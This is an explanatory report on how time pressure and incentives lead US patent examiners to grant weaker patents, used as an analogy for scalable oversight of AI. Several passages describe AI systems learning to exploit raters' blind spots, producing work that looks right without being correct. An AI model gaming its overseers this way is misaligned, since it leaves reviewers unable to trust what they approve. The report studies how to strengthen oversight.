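# Patent examination under time limits and what it teaches about overseeing AI

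## How patents are examined and what scalable oversight means

A patent gives its owner the right to stop other people from making, using, selling or importing an invention. In the United States, this right generally lasts for up to 20 years from the date of the application. In return, the inventor has to describe the invention publicly. Examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), most of them engineers and scientists, decide who gets a patent. They have about 20 hours for each application on average, according to *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In that time, an examiner has to check the statements of somebody who may have worked on the invention for years and often has a patent lawyer to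 help with the wording.

Scalable oversight is a research problem in AI safety. As AI systems get better at programming, mathematics and science, the people who judge their work fall behind, so researchers are looking for ways of judging that stay reliable. In both AI oversight and patent examination, an overseer, meaning anyone who must accept or reject a claim or a piece of work, has little time and faces a party who knows more. Patent offices have dealt with this difficulty for generations and kept records of what happened, so they are worth studying, though how far the resemblance goes is a separate question.

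### From filing to decision

Suppose an inventor has built a walking stick that lights the ground. Two parts of her application matter most. The description, which lawyers call the specification, explains what the thing is and how to make and use it. The claims are numbered sentences that define what the owner may stop others from doing, and nearly all the argument is about them. Her first claim (an imaginary one) runs:

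> 1. A walking stick comprising a hollow shaft, a lamp in the lower end of the shaft, and a pressure switch in the tip that turns the lamp on when the tip touches the ground.

The claim covers every stick with those features, whatever its length or material. Each feature she adds makes the claim narrower, so it stops fewer competitors but is easier to defend. She must also tell the patent office about any relevant earlier documents she knows of, because US law puts a duty of candour on applicants.

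USPTO staff first check that the papers are complete and the fees paid. A contractor then classifies the application by technology, which determines which of nine technology centers receives it and which art unit within that center. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, describe an art unit as a group of eight to fifteen examiners who work in the same field. The unit's supervisor picks the examiner. USPTO officials told GAO that supervisors choose examiners by workload, not by their skills or the application's difficulty. Frakes and Wasserman treat the choice within a unit as generally random, which lets researchers compare examiners without worrying that some picked easier cases. Applicants, however, may get an examiner who never studied the technology. Examiners in GAO's focus groups complained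 of having to review technologies that weren't taught when they were students.

The examiner reads the application and searches the prior art, which is everything already public that he must compare with the invention, such as older patents, published applications, journal articles and products in shops. The search takes 40 to 50 percent of his time. He then writes a first office action, a letter that accepts or rejects the claims and gives reasons for any rejection. The reasons matter because the law presumes that an application qualifies until the examiner shows otherwise. Some applications pass at this point, but more often the examiner rejects some or all of the claims.

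The inventor can then argue against the rejection or amend her claims. She might add to claim 1 "and a timer that keeps the lamp on for three seconds after the tip leaves the ground", hoping that nobody has done that before. The examiner considers her answer and either allows the claims or issues a final rejection.

After a "final" rejection, an applicant can drop the matter or keep seeking a patent. For a fee, she can file a request for continued examination, which reopens the same application. She can also file a continuation, a new application with new claims that reuses the earlier application's description and filing date. (Successful applicants can do this too, as long as they file before the first patent issues.) Or she can appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal of administrative judges inside the USPTO, and from there to the federal courts. The board received 3,952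 appeals in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, according to USPTO's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026).

A granted patent can still be challenged. A third party, typically a company that the owner has accused of copying, can ask the same board for an inter partes review, in which both sides argue before administrative judges about whether the prior art makes the claims old or obvious. The judges have three months from the patent owner's preliminary response to decide whether to take the case, and a year from taking it to rule, according to USPTO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026). Few patents are challenged this way. The board received 1,437 petitions against granted patents in fiscal 2025, 95 percent of them for inter partes review, while the office grants about 365,000 patents a year. Plaintiffs also filed about 3,900 patent lawsuits in district courts in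 2024, according to Unified Patents data cited by GAO. Even with those lawsuits included, the examiner seems to be the last official to consider whether the great majority of patents should exist.

### The four legal requirements

An examiner can judge two of the requirements from the application alone, without a search. The first is eligible subject matter. A walking stick is eligible because it is a manufactured article, but a claim to "the idea of lighting the path in front of a walker" would fail, since nobody may patent an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon. The second is clear disclosure. A skilled reader must be able to learn from the description how to make and use the stick, and the claims must make clear what they cover. If claim 1 called for "a switch of suitable sensitivity", a competitor could not tell which switches to avoid.

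To judge novelty, the examiner has to search the prior art, but the question is still narrow. He asks whether any single earlier document or product contains every feature of the claim. Suppose he finds a 1931 patent for a hollow walking stick with a lamp in its lower end, switched on by a button in the handle. That stick is very close to the claimed one, but it has no pressure switch in the tip, so the claim is new.

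A new claim must also be nonobvious, which means that the step from what was known to what she claims would not have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art." The 1931 stick lacks a switch that closes on contact with the ground, so the examiner looks for one, and it may be in a patent that has nothing to do with walking sticks. Suppose he finds it in a patent for children's shoes that light up when the heel comes down. Together the stick and the shoe have every feature of claim 1, but he still has to explain why an ordinary designer of walking sticks would have thought of putting the shoe's switch in the stick. The applicant's lawyer will answer that anyone could have improved the 1931 stick, yet for some ninety years nobody did. The examiner also has to guard against hindsight, since he has just read an application that explains exactly how to combine the two.

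If 200 earlier documents are relevant, checking novelty takes at most 200 comparisons, but checking obviousness could involve any of 19,900 pairs or 1,313,400 sets of three. Examiners don't go through all these combinations. They start with the closest document and look for whatever part of the invention it lacks, and much of their skill is in guessing where to find that part. The search still takes hours, and so does writing the argument afterwards. Frakes and Wasserman therefore regard obviousness rejections as especially slow, even slower than rejections for lack of novelty. If examiners run short of time, the effects should appear first in obviousness rejections.

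### Scale

According to GAO, the USPTO received about 527,000 new applications in fiscal 2024, granted about 365,000 patents, and ended the year with 8,944 examiners. That is about 59 new applications per examiner. Many of the year's grants went to applications from earlier years, so dividing grants by applications does not give the grant rate (the share of decided applications that become patents).

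A year later there were 9,086 examiners. The USPTO reports 475,223 new applications for fiscal 2025. This figure is lower than the earlier one because it uses a narrower count, on which filings rose by 2 percent. For fiscal 2027 the USPTO forecasts 630,000 applications, of which 494,000 are original filings. The remaining 136,000 are presumably mostly requests for continued examination, which return old applications to examiners.

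The backlog of unexamined applications grew from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025, by which time the average wait for a first office action had reached 20.5 months. Each application gets about twenty hours of an examiner's time. GAO's *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality*, published in November 2026, puts the backlog at about 756,000 that August. To reduce it, the patent office has required examiners to review more applications, cut their training and expanded the use of AI search tools.

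### Scalable oversight

AI developers rely heavily on ratings to train their models. People or other AI systems judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that were rated well. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. A rater who cannot find the flaw in a long computer program will approve it, and the model then learns to write programs that look right to that rater, whether or not they are correct. Scalable oversight means methods of judging AI work that remain reliable as the AI becomes more capable than its overseers. Three families of proposals are relevant to the comparison with patents.

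In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge less capable than either. Proponents hope that pointing out a flaw in a false argument is easier than building a false argument without flaws, so that a judge who could not have answered the question alone can still tell who won.

Recursive oversight covers two related ideas. One is to split a hard judgement into easier ones until each is small enough for the overseer to check. The other is to check a modest AI system first, use it to help check a stronger one, and repeat the process with increasingly strong systems. In both cases, a mistake at one stage can invalidate everything that depends on it.

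AI-assisted review is the most conventional approach. An AI searches, criticises or summarises the work, and a human or another AI makes the decision. Someone reviewing a long program might check only a list of suspected bugs from an AI, which saves a lot of time but means missing any bugs that aren't on the list.

Patent practice has a rough counterpart to each of these. An inter partes review is a contest between two interested parties before judges who usually know less about the technology than either side's experts. Junior examiners need a senior colleague's signature on their decisions. Since July 2025, examiners have had to run an AI similarity search when they examine an application, which is a direct example of AI-assisted review.

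No published work seems to compare patent examination with scalable oversight directly. The closest is *Supervising unreliable experts*, a short blog post about organisations in general. In it, yondonfu argues that companies have always had to supervise people who know more than their supervisors, and that they manage it with peer reviews, reporting hierarchies and exercises in which colleagues deliberately attack a plan. The post does not discuss patents. Its experts are unreliable because everybody makes mistakes, whereas a patent applicant stands to gain when the examiner makes a mistake in the applicant's favour. That makes the applicant a better model for an AI system that has learned to win approval. The mapping in the table is original to this report.

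| | Patent examination | Oversight of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim | An applicant, often with a lawyer | An AI system that offers an answer, a program or a piece of research |
| Who checks it | An examiner | A human reviewer, or an AI reviewer |
| What the checker lacks | Time, and the applicant's knowledge of the invention | Time, and more and more often the ability to follow the work |
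| What counts as an error | A wrong grant (a patent that fails a legal requirement) or a wrong rejection | Accepting bad work, or refusing good work |
| Who bears the cost | Competitors and the public for a wrong grant, the inventor for a wrong rejection | Users and bystanders for bad work, the developer and would-be users for a wrong refusal |

The comparisons in the first two rows hold fairly well. The third holds only in part, because an examiner is usually a trained engineer or scientist who could understand the invention with another week, while a person overseeing a sufficiently capable AI might not understand its work even with unlimited time. The comparison in the row on errors is the weakest. Congress wrote the four requirements into law and courts have spent a long time interpreting them, so people who disagree about a patent are at least disagreeing about the same question, but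 nobody has written down what a correct answer would be for much of what AI systems produce.

The table leaves out a difference in how far each verdict's effects reach. An examiner's rejection changes one application, though patent lawyers do learn, slowly and from a modest number of cases, what examiners let through. When developers train an AI system on an overseer's verdicts, every verdict helps shape the system, which can learn to exploit a blind spot that the overseer shows often enough.

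## What happens when examiners get fewer hours

### How the patent office allots hours

The patent office allots an examiner about 20 hours per application on average, but these examination hours vary widely with the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Examiners are on the General Schedule (GS), the main pay scale for US federal employees. They start between GS-5 and GS-12, depending on education and experience, and most who stay reach GS-14. Complicated technologies get more hours. Within a technology, each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10 to 15 percent, presumably because a better examiner needs less time.

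Frakes and Wasserman give the hours an examiner gets per application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and in compound tools (single implements that do several jobs), one of the least complex. In AI, a GS-7 examiner gets 45.1 hours and a GS-14 examiner gets 23.4. In compound tools, the hours fall from 19.7 to 10.2. In both fields, an examiner who rises from GS-7 to GS-14 loses about half the time for each application.

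The hours set a quota for an examiner's total work, so he may spend 30 hours on a difficult application if he makes up the time on others. The office strongly encourages him to meet the quota every two weeks. In an example from USPTO's training slides for fiscal 2026, an examiner who does 72.7 hours' worth of work in 69 hours of examining scores 105 percent. Examiners get additional time for some applications, for instance when the applicant's lawyer asks for an interview or submits a very long list of earlier documents.

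Most of these allotments date from 1976, when there was far less prior art to search. The USPTO added two hours to every application in 2010. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had also given more time, from October 2019, to the examiners who had the least, and that it planned further increases for October 2020. Some allotments are therefore now more generous than the ones Frakes and Wasserman studied.

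### Following the same examiners through promotions

Frakes and Wasserman studied the effect of hours by following individual examiners as they were promoted. Promoted examiners keep receiving the same sort of applications but have to decide them faster, so their decisions should change if hours matter. Comparing examiners who have many hours with examiners who have few would not isolate this effect, because the two groups differ in other ways. Some examiners are more lenient than others, and those who stay for ten years may not resemble those who leave after two.

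They collected the records of all 1.4 million ordinary patent applications that inventors filed from March 2001 onwards and that the office had finished with by July 2012. Freedom of information requests gave them the grades and starting dates of about 9,000 examiners. Some 1.16 million applications went into the main estimates, and 68 percent of these became patents. Their model is, in words:

> chance of a grant = examiner's own baseline + year + pay grade + experience + characteristics of the application + error

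The first term is an examiner fixed effect. It gives each examiner a separate baseline, so the estimated effect of a promotion reflects only changes in the same person's behaviour, and an examiner who was lenient from the first day adds nothing to it. The year term accounts for changes that affect the whole office, such as a new policy. Frakes and Wasserman left experience and application characteristics out of their simplest version and added them in others.

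Frakes and Wasserman published the study in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2017. The estimates in the table come from their revised manuscript and differ slightly from those in the 2014 working paper. The last two columns show how far an examiner's grant rate had risen above his own rate at GS-7.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, AI | Rise in grant rate, simplest version (points) | Rise with experience in the model (points) |
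|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | 0 | 0 |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign first office actions | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

In the simplest version, the grant rate rises with every promotion and ends 18.6 percentage points higher (19.0 in the working paper). Controlling for experience cuts the rise to 10.3 points (10.8 in the working paper). The difference is large because grant rates rise by about 7 points between an examiner's first two years and the next two, regardless of grade, and most promotions from the lowest grades happen in those same years. The simplest version therefore includes much of that rise in its estimate of the effect of promotion.

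A third version covers only examiners who began the period at GS-7 and reached GS-14 by the end, so the same people appear at every grade. Their grant rate rose by 10.4 points (9.3 in the working paper). This group decided only about 49,000 applications, and the margin of error is about 6 points either way. The grant rate of a larger group, examiners followed from GS-11 to GS-14, rose by 9.7 points. A rise of about ten points when the hours are halved is therefore a better summary than nineteen.

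The other changes fit the idea that examiners were running short of time. Obviousness rejections, the slowest kind, became a smaller share of the rejections examiners made. For each application, Frakes and Wasserman calculated obviousness as a share of the kinds of rejection the examiner used, so an application rejected as both obvious and not new scored 50 percent. The average score was 45 percent, and by GS-14 it had fallen by 5.0 percentage points, or by 4.6 after controlling for experience. The measure is crude because it counts a rejection of one minor claim the same as a rejection of the whole application.

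Examiners also seem to have searched less. Every patent lists the prior art that the applicant and the examiner found, and on average the examiner supplied 55 percent of it. That share fell by 5.1 percentage points from GS-7 to GS-14, but by only 2.0 points when the model controlled for experience. This is the weakest of the results, both because controlling for experience shrinks the drop and because the data cover only granted applications, and promotions changed which applications were granted.

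### Other explanations for the rise

Before this study, the best evidence on examiners' careers was Lemley and Sampat's *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (2012). According to Frakes and Wasserman, it covered 10,000 applications filed in January 2001 and found that examiners with more years in the office granted more patents. Lemley and Sampat had no data on grades and acknowledged that shorter hours might explain the pattern. Selection might also explain it, if lenient examiners are more likely to stay. And because the applications all came from a single month, the effect of experience cannot be separated from the effect of when examiners were hired. The most experienced examiners in 2001 had also been hired earliest, and perhaps trained differently.

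The effect of experience is hard to isolate because an examiner's start date and the current year together determine his experience. A model with a baseline for each examiner and a term for each year therefore cannot estimate the effect of each additional year in the job. To get around this, Frakes and Wasserman grouped experience into two-year blocks, which assumes, for instance, that an examiner in his fifth year behaves like one in his sixth. They report that wider blocks gave the same pattern. Grant rates rose early in a career, stayed level for a few years, and returned to their starting level by the fourteenth year. Experience alone therefore does not explain why senior examiners grant more.

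Changes in grant rates between promotions support the same conclusion. Examiners' grant rates jumped when they reached GS-14 and then gradually fell. After eight years at that grade, the rates were more than 5 percentage points below their level on arrival. This decline suggests that examiners learn to write better rejections, and that each promotion partly undoes the gain by giving them less time. Higher pay is an unlikely cause of the jumps, because examiners also get raises within a grade, where grant rates fell. Grant rates also didn't rise before promotions, which they probably would have if the office had promoted people just as they became more lenient. Examiners who were promoted quickly were also stricter than those promoted slowly. The pattern at GS-12 and GS-13 calls for caution, because few examiners stay at those grades for long and the data come mostly from people whose careers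 had stalled.

Frakes and Wasserman also checked whether promoted examiners simply received better applications. They looked at whether the applicant was a large organisation and whether it had already filed in Europe or Japan, neither of which an examiner can influence. The share of applications with earlier foreign filings did not change meaningfully with promotion. The share from large organisations rose slightly up to GS-11 and then stayed flat. Grant rates rose with promotion in all 37 technology groups, although in a few they dipped after the first promotion.

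Supervision is the explanation they have most trouble ruling out. Up to GS-13, a senior colleague has to sign an examiner's decisions. An examiner can then earn the right to sign first office actions alone, and at GS-14 he signs everything alone. The last two promotions thus reduce both time and supervision, and either change could lead to more grants. But when the model controls for experience, 6.6 of the 10.3 points come before an examiner may sign anything alone, so the end of formal review cannot explain the whole increase.

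Supervisors might still informally check an examiner's work less closely as they come to trust him. Frakes and Wasserman give two arguments against this explanation, but neither rules it out. The first is that obviousness rejections fell most, and a slacking examiner would have no reason to single those out. But these rejections take the most work, so a lazy examiner would drop them first, just as a hurried one would. The second is that supervisors would have to relax at each promotion and then slowly tighten up again to produce the jumps and declines in grant rates. But the same pattern would appear if supervision dropped at a promotion and stayed low while the examiner went on learning.

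The early promotions are the best evidence that hours matter, because the rules about review don't change then. The last two promotions reduce both hours and review, so nobody can say how much of the increase comes from each.

### Are the additional patents wrong grants?

A higher grant rate does not necessarily mean a higher error rate. GS-7 examiners, who have more time and supervisors to impress, might be rejecting applications that deserve patents, and might stop doing so once they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman rule this out by assuming that examiners who have enough time decide correctly on average. If so, grants that appear only when time is short are mostly mistakes. The assumption is reasonable, but grant rates can't be used to test it, so Frakes and Wasserman looked for signs that the additional patents were weak.

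Nobody can identify which patents are the additional ones. But if examiners grant more patents after a promotion and the average quality of their patents falls, the additional ones must be worse on average than the rest, provided nothing else is lowering quality.

In the 2014 working paper, Frakes and Wasserman measured patent quality by renewals and citations. Owners have to pay fees to keep a patent in force, and they tend to stop paying for patents that earn them nothing. Patents from GS-14 examiners were 21 to 22 percentage points less likely than those from GS-7 examiners to be renewed at four years, and 42 points less likely to be renewed at eight. Citations by later patents rose slightly over an examiner's first promotions and then fell, but the difference between GS-7 and GS-14 was too small to distinguish from chance.

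The eight-year figure is too large for extra grants alone to explain. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had GS-7 hours, the overall grant rate would fall by 14 points, from 68 percent to about 54. A GS-14 examiner, at 19 points above that, would grant about 73 percent. With GS-7 hours, he would therefore have refused about 26 percent of the patents he granted. Even if owners had let all of those patents lapse, the average renewal rate would have dropped by 26 points at most. Something else must also be lowering renewals, and it may account for part of the four-year figure too. In any case, renewal measures commercial value, and many valid patents are worthless.

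The revised manuscript replaces both measures with a better one, whether the European and Japanese patent offices also granted a patent for the same invention. Those offices apply broadly similar standards and spend considerably more on each application, so their decisions give some idea of what an American examiner might have decided with more time. Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied to both foreign offices. Both offices granted the patent in 44 percent of cases. Patents from GS-14 examiners were 7.0 percentage points less likely to be granted by both than patents from GS-7 examiners, even after controlling for experience.

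About one in seven of a GS-14 examiner's patents is additional, according to the estimate that controls for experience. For these patents alone to lower the average success rate abroad by 7 points, they would have to succeed there about 50 points less often than the others, which means hardly ever. This calculation is rough, because inventors who file on three continents are not typical, and the margin of error in the foreign results would allow a gap as small as 20 points. Even that gap would make the additional patents clearly weaker than the rest.

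The timing fits less well. By GS-12, success abroad had already dropped by 5.6 of the 7.0 points, but less than half of the rise in the grant rate had happened. The later promotions, where experience is easiest to separate from grade, added very little to the drop. The foreign offices are also an imperfect check, since they may examine different claims and make mistakes of their own. Frakes and Wasserman say only that the additional patents are more questionable than the typical one, whether or not they are invalid. Many of them are probably wrong grants, but the number is unknown.

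### Would more hours help?

Frakes and Wasserman also estimated the effect of hours directly. Doubling everybody's time would lower the grant rate by 9 to 24 points, which would mean 40,000 to 100,000 fewer patents a year. Giving all examiners GS-7 hours would mean 40,000 to 45,000 fewer. The second estimate rests on the simplest version of the model, without experience, so it is probably too high. (The working paper had put it at 60,000 to 80,000.)

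One argument for leaving the hours alone is that extra time has diminishing returns. An examiner finds the most relevant documents first, so the fortieth hour of work turns up less than the tenth. The table allows a crude test of this. Promotion from GS-7 to GS-12 takes away 30 percent of a GS-7 examiner's hours, and promotion from GS-12 to GS-14 takes away another 18 percent of that original amount. With experience in the model, the grant rate rises by 4.9 points over the first stretch and 5.4 over the second. An hour therefore matters nearly twice as much when examiners have fewer hours, which is consistent with diminishing returns. In the simplest version of the model, however, the rises are 11.5 and 7.1 points, so an hour matters about equally in both stretches. Neither version shows returns falling to zero by GS-7, so even the examiners with the most time might decide some cases differently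 if they had more.

Extra examination time can still be worth having when its returns diminish, but the patent office has to weigh it against the backlog. With a fixed budget, the office can decide only half as many applications if it spends twice as long on each. Frakes and Wasserman suspect that it puts too much weight on speed, because a backlog is easier to measure than the quality of a decision. The office itself has called the balance between quality, time and cost a "well-documented challenge", according to Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025).

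### Higher quotas since 2025

Examiners have complained about time for years. Frakes and Wasserman report that in 2010 one examiner told a consultant hired to review the hours that there was "not enough time to do a proper job", and a junior colleague said he felt he was "fighting for my life". GAO heard much the same in the six focus groups it held for its April 2025 report, with nearly 50 examiners from most of the technology centers. According to IPWatchdog's *GAO Says USPTO Falls Short on Oversight, Patent Quality Efforts* (2025), examiners overwhelmingly said that the office still judged them by output, not by how thoroughly they searched or how sound their decisions were. GAO concluded that this leads them to skimp on slow work such as evaluating complex prior art.

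The focus groups would prove little on their own, because they included only 50 people, about half a percent of the workforce, and employees in any job rarely say they have too much time. They carry more weight because participants described the same pattern that Frakes and Wasserman found in the records, which is that the slowest work suffers first. The patent office could not show that its remedies had helped. In fiscal 2021 it changed examiners' appraisals to put more emphasis on quality, but GAO found that it never evaluated whether quality improved. The office also had not evaluated the outcomes of seven of the 14 pilot programs that GAO looked at.

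Six months later, on 1 October 2025, the office raised the minimum output for examiners from 95 to 100 percent of their production goal, according to Datta and Shinbashi (2026), two patent lawyers. An examiner who had been working at the old minimum now has about 5 percent less time for each application, roughly half the reduction that comes with a promotion. If the relationship that Frakes and Wasserman measured still holds, that examiner's grant rate would rise by about a percentage point, though this is a guess from old data. The office also cut the credit examiners get for about 8,500 applications a year whose claims another country's patent office had already found allowable.

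Some examiners expect quality to slip, according to *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025), an article from the legal news service MLex. The same changes gave supervisors more tasks, which could leave them less time to check other people's decisions.

The new rules also affected interviews, in which an examiner and the applicant's lawyer discuss the case. Examiners automatically get one hour for an interview in each round, and a second needs a supervisor's approval. Many lawyers took this as a cap. The office said in July 2026 that it was not, according to *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Snell & Wilmer.

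All this was meant to shrink the backlog, and to some extent it has. In April 2026, USPTO (2026) announced that examiners were issuing more first office actions than the office was receiving new applications, for the first time in nearly a decade. It said that quality was improving too. But progress has been slower than planned. Squires (2026), the office's director, told Congress that the backlog would fall from 788,229 in September 2025 to about 688,000 a year later. By August 2026 it had fallen to about 756,000, roughly a third of the planned reduction. GAO reported in November 2026 that the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11 percent since January 2025. One possible reason is that hurrying through first office actions can shrink the backlog while later rounds pile up.

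GAO's larger worry is that examiners are leaving. The share who left rose from 2.9 percent in fiscal 2020 to 7.6 percent in fiscal 2025, and was the same over the twelve months to August 2026. In a workforce of about 9,000, that is a rise from about 260 people a year to nearly 700. The examiners' union, former officials and others told GAO that higher quotas and less training could keep people leaving and make examination worse. GAO calculates that unless fewer leave, the office is unlikely to reach its goal of fewer than 599,000 waiting applications before 2031, even with examiners doing more work.

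The office is hiring to fill the gap, and its new examiners start on real applications earlier in their training, according to IPO's *USPTO Officials Highlight Backlog Reduction, AI Tools, and Anti-Fraud Efforts*, an account by an association of patent owners. But under the hours schedule, a GS-7 examiner gets nearly twice as long for each application as a GS-14 examiner, so the office needs almost two beginners to replace one veteran. Senior examiners also have to spend time checking the beginners' work.

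Losing veterans doesn't necessarily lead to more wrong grants, though. Frakes and Wasserman write that their results challenge the common belief that keeping examiners is vital to patent quality, since beginners have more time and grant less. But their beginners joined before the recent cuts in training. Within a grade, examiners who had been there for years were also stricter than new arrivals, apparently because they had learned how to build a rejection. An office that loses its veterans and also hurries its beginners could lack both experienced examiners and the time to examine applications well.

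### Checking AI output in less time

Frakes and Wasserman's study is not about AI, so what follows is extrapolation. A company whose engineers review AI-written code could run a cleaner experiment. It could give the same reviewers similar programs, randomly assign how many minutes each program gets, and plant bugs in some of them. The company could then count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections directly, instead of using foreign patent offices' decisions or renewal fees as proxies.

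The patent results suggest checking whether one kind of objection disappears, even if overall acceptance rises only a little. In patents, it was the objection that requires combining two documents and explaining why they belong together. The nearest equivalent in code is probably a bug in how two files interact, when each file looks fine alone. A hurried reviewer would still notice a missing test or a badly named variable, so his comments might look as diligent as ever.

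The patent office also shows how easily an organisation can lose track of what effect its checks have. When it promotes its most trusted examiners, it both gives them less time and stops reviewing their work, so it cannot tell which change does the harm. A company has the same problem if it lets its best engineers approve AI-written code alone and also gives them more of it to approve. With little extra effort, it could measure the effect of each change by making them some months apart or for different teams.

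The results carry over to AI oversight only in part. The examiners in the study could understand the inventions they reviewed, so more hours led to better searches and better arguments. If a reviewer can't understand an AI system's work at all, more hours may not help. AI reviewers could also face far deeper cuts in time than any in the patent data. Promotions cut examiners' time by half over a whole career, and filing fees and lawyers' bills limit how many applications the office receives. An AI system can produce ten times as much code next month at little extra cost, and the same reviewers would then have a tenth of the time for each piece.

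## Why an examiner short of time grants rather than rejects

Hurried examiners grant more patents, but hurry alone does not explain why. An examiner who runs out of time before deciding could just as well reject the application, as a bank clerk withholds a loan until the checks are finished. Whether an examiner tends to grant or reject depends on who has the burden of proof, which tasks earn credit, when the deadlines fall and where the office gets its income. Most of these favour granting, but deadlines favour rejection, at least at first.

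### The presumption in the applicant's favour

The law presumes that an application qualifies for a patent, so an examiner who does not set out reasons for rejecting it has to grant it, as Wasserman (2019) told a Senate subcommittee in *Promoting the Useful Arts*. Lei and Wright (2009), in *Why Weak Patents?*, quote a patent lawyer teaching law students: "I do not have to prove my invention is patentable." A former examiner told Lei and Wright how sad he had felt when he had "a gut feeling" that an application was bad but could not find the prior art to reject it.

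Suppose the examiner of the lighted walking stick has found the 1931 stick and suspects that somebody has already put a contact switch in a tip or a heel, but he runs out of time before he finds the patent for the children's shoe. He can't reject the claim on suspicion alone, so he allows it. If the inventor had to prove that her stick was not obvious, he would reject the claim after the same unfinished search.

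*Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) reports that examiners are instructed to allow an application if they find no basis for rejecting it within the allotted hours. This rule has a practical justification, since no search can prove that an invention is new. A document the examiner hasn't read might describe it, so an examiner who had to be certain would never finish.

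Rejecting also takes more work than allowing. Lei and Wright point out that examiners have to write a detailed analysis when they reject an application but often give no reasons when they allow one. Under the office's manual, examiners should also search for prior art against the amendments they expect the applicant to make, a step that matters only if they plan to reject.

In *Reasoned Decisionmaking vs. Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Duffy (2019) argues that the patent office should have to study each question carefully and explain its decisions, as courts require of other federal agencies. If that meant written reasons for every grant, allowing a doubtful claim would no longer be quicker than rejecting it. But most decided applications become patents, so examiners would have to write many more explanations, and without extra hours they would have less time to search for prior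 art.

### Credit for finished work

The patent office measures an examiner's output in counts, its unit of work credit. According to GAO, a first office action earns 1.25 counts and later actions earn at most 0.5. *Procrastination in the Workplace* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2016) puts the maximum for one application at two counts. If the average application gets 20 hours, a count is worth roughly 10 hours, so a first action earns credit for about 12.5 hours of work and a later one for at most 5. An examiner in one of GAO's focus groups said that a final rejection came with four hours.

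Examiners receive part of their credit only when a case closes. An examiner can close it at once by granting the patent, but a rejection closes it only if the applicant gives up or files a request for continued examination, which the office also treats as closing the case. An examiner who finds a better objection late needs to issue a second non-final rejection, which earns no credit. A grant can therefore be tempting even if it earns no more than a rejection, because it is the only way to close the case without depending on the applicant.

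Examiners can earn bonuses for output and timeliness, but GAO found no similar bonuses for quality. One examiner said that a colleague could be marked down for quality and keep the job, but "if you don't meet [output] you are gone from the job."

An examiner who grants a bad patent takes some risk. Lei and Wright describe quality reviewers who checked samples of allowed patents for claims that a court would strike down, and a former examiner told them that nobody wants his patent to be the one in the newspapers. But supervisors review only about 6 percent of office actions for quality, so a wrong grant will probably go unnoticed, while a missed quota shows up within two weeks.

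### Rushed rejections at the deadline

If rushed examiners simply granted whatever was in front of them, grants should jump just before each two-week quota falls due. Frakes and Wasserman tested this in their study of procrastination, using the date of every office action on nearly two million applications filed between March 2001 and July 2012. Examiners completed nearly half of all first actions on the last day of a quota period, compared with the roughly 10 percent expected if they had spread them evenly.

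Frakes and Wasserman then compared each examiner's last-day decisions with the same examiner's decisions on other days, controlling for the year, pay grade, experience, technology and some characteristics of the applicant.

| Outcome | Difference when the first action came on the last day |
|---|---|
| Examiner allows the application at the first action | 10 percentage points lower, a fall of about 87 percent |
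| Examiner issues a second non-final rejection | 1.4 to 2 points higher |
| Application eventually becomes a patent | 1.8 points lower |
| European and Japanese offices both grant the patent too | 0.6 points lower |
| Applicant files a request for continued examination | 2.4 points higher |
| Length of the examination | 50 days longer |

Examiners rejected far more applications at the deadline. Patent lawyers call these hasty decisions "shotgun" rejections. A first rejection earns the full 1.25 counts, and the examiner can correct a mistaken one in the next round but can't take back an allowance. Most of the rejected applicants still got their patents, after a longer wait. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that these delays may account for up to 17 percent of the growth in the backlog over those years.

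The last-day applications may have been different from the start. Examiners might save close calls, which are more likely to be rejected, for the end of the period, as Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge in their 2024 paper. But there is some evidence for procrastination. Working from home takes examiners away from their supervisors without giving them more close calls. When examiners began to do it, the share of first actions they finished on the last day immediately rose by 7 percentage points, though it returned to its earlier level after several years.

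In 2011 the office began paying bonuses based on the average number of days an examiner took to complete office actions. The bonuses were small, at most 0.75 percent of salary each quarter plus up to 1 percent for a consistent year. Senior examiners finished 40 to 48 percent of their first actions on the last day before the reform, and a little over 20 percent after it. In the three years before the reform, they allowed 5 percent of applications at the first action on the last day and 23 percent on other days. In the three years after it, they allowed 18 percent on the last day and on other days alike. Accuracy, measured against the European office's decisions, did not fall.

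Examiners short of time therefore don't always err in the applicant's favour. If another round is still to come, wrongly rejecting an application is safer than wrongly granting it. Once the hours for the whole application have run out, they grant, because an application is presumed patentable unless the examiner shows otherwise. This would explain why rushing within a two-week period hardly changes the final result, while permanently losing hours at each promotion does change it.

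### An office that lives on granted patents

The patent office has depended on fees for its funding since 1991, and Wasserman gives the figures for fiscal 2016. Examining an application cost about $4,200 on average, but a large company paid only $1,600 for it, which left the office $2,600 short. The office could recover that money only if the examiner granted the patent. It then collected an issue fee of $1,510 and, if the owner kept the patent in force to the end, renewal fees of $1,600, $3,600 and $7,400, for a total of $14,110.

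The poorest applicants pay a quarter of these rates. An inventor at that rate paid $400 at the start and about $3,530 in later fees if she renewed every time, so the office lost money on her application whether it granted or rejected it. An office that needed money would gain more by granting patents to large companies and in fields where owners usually renew.

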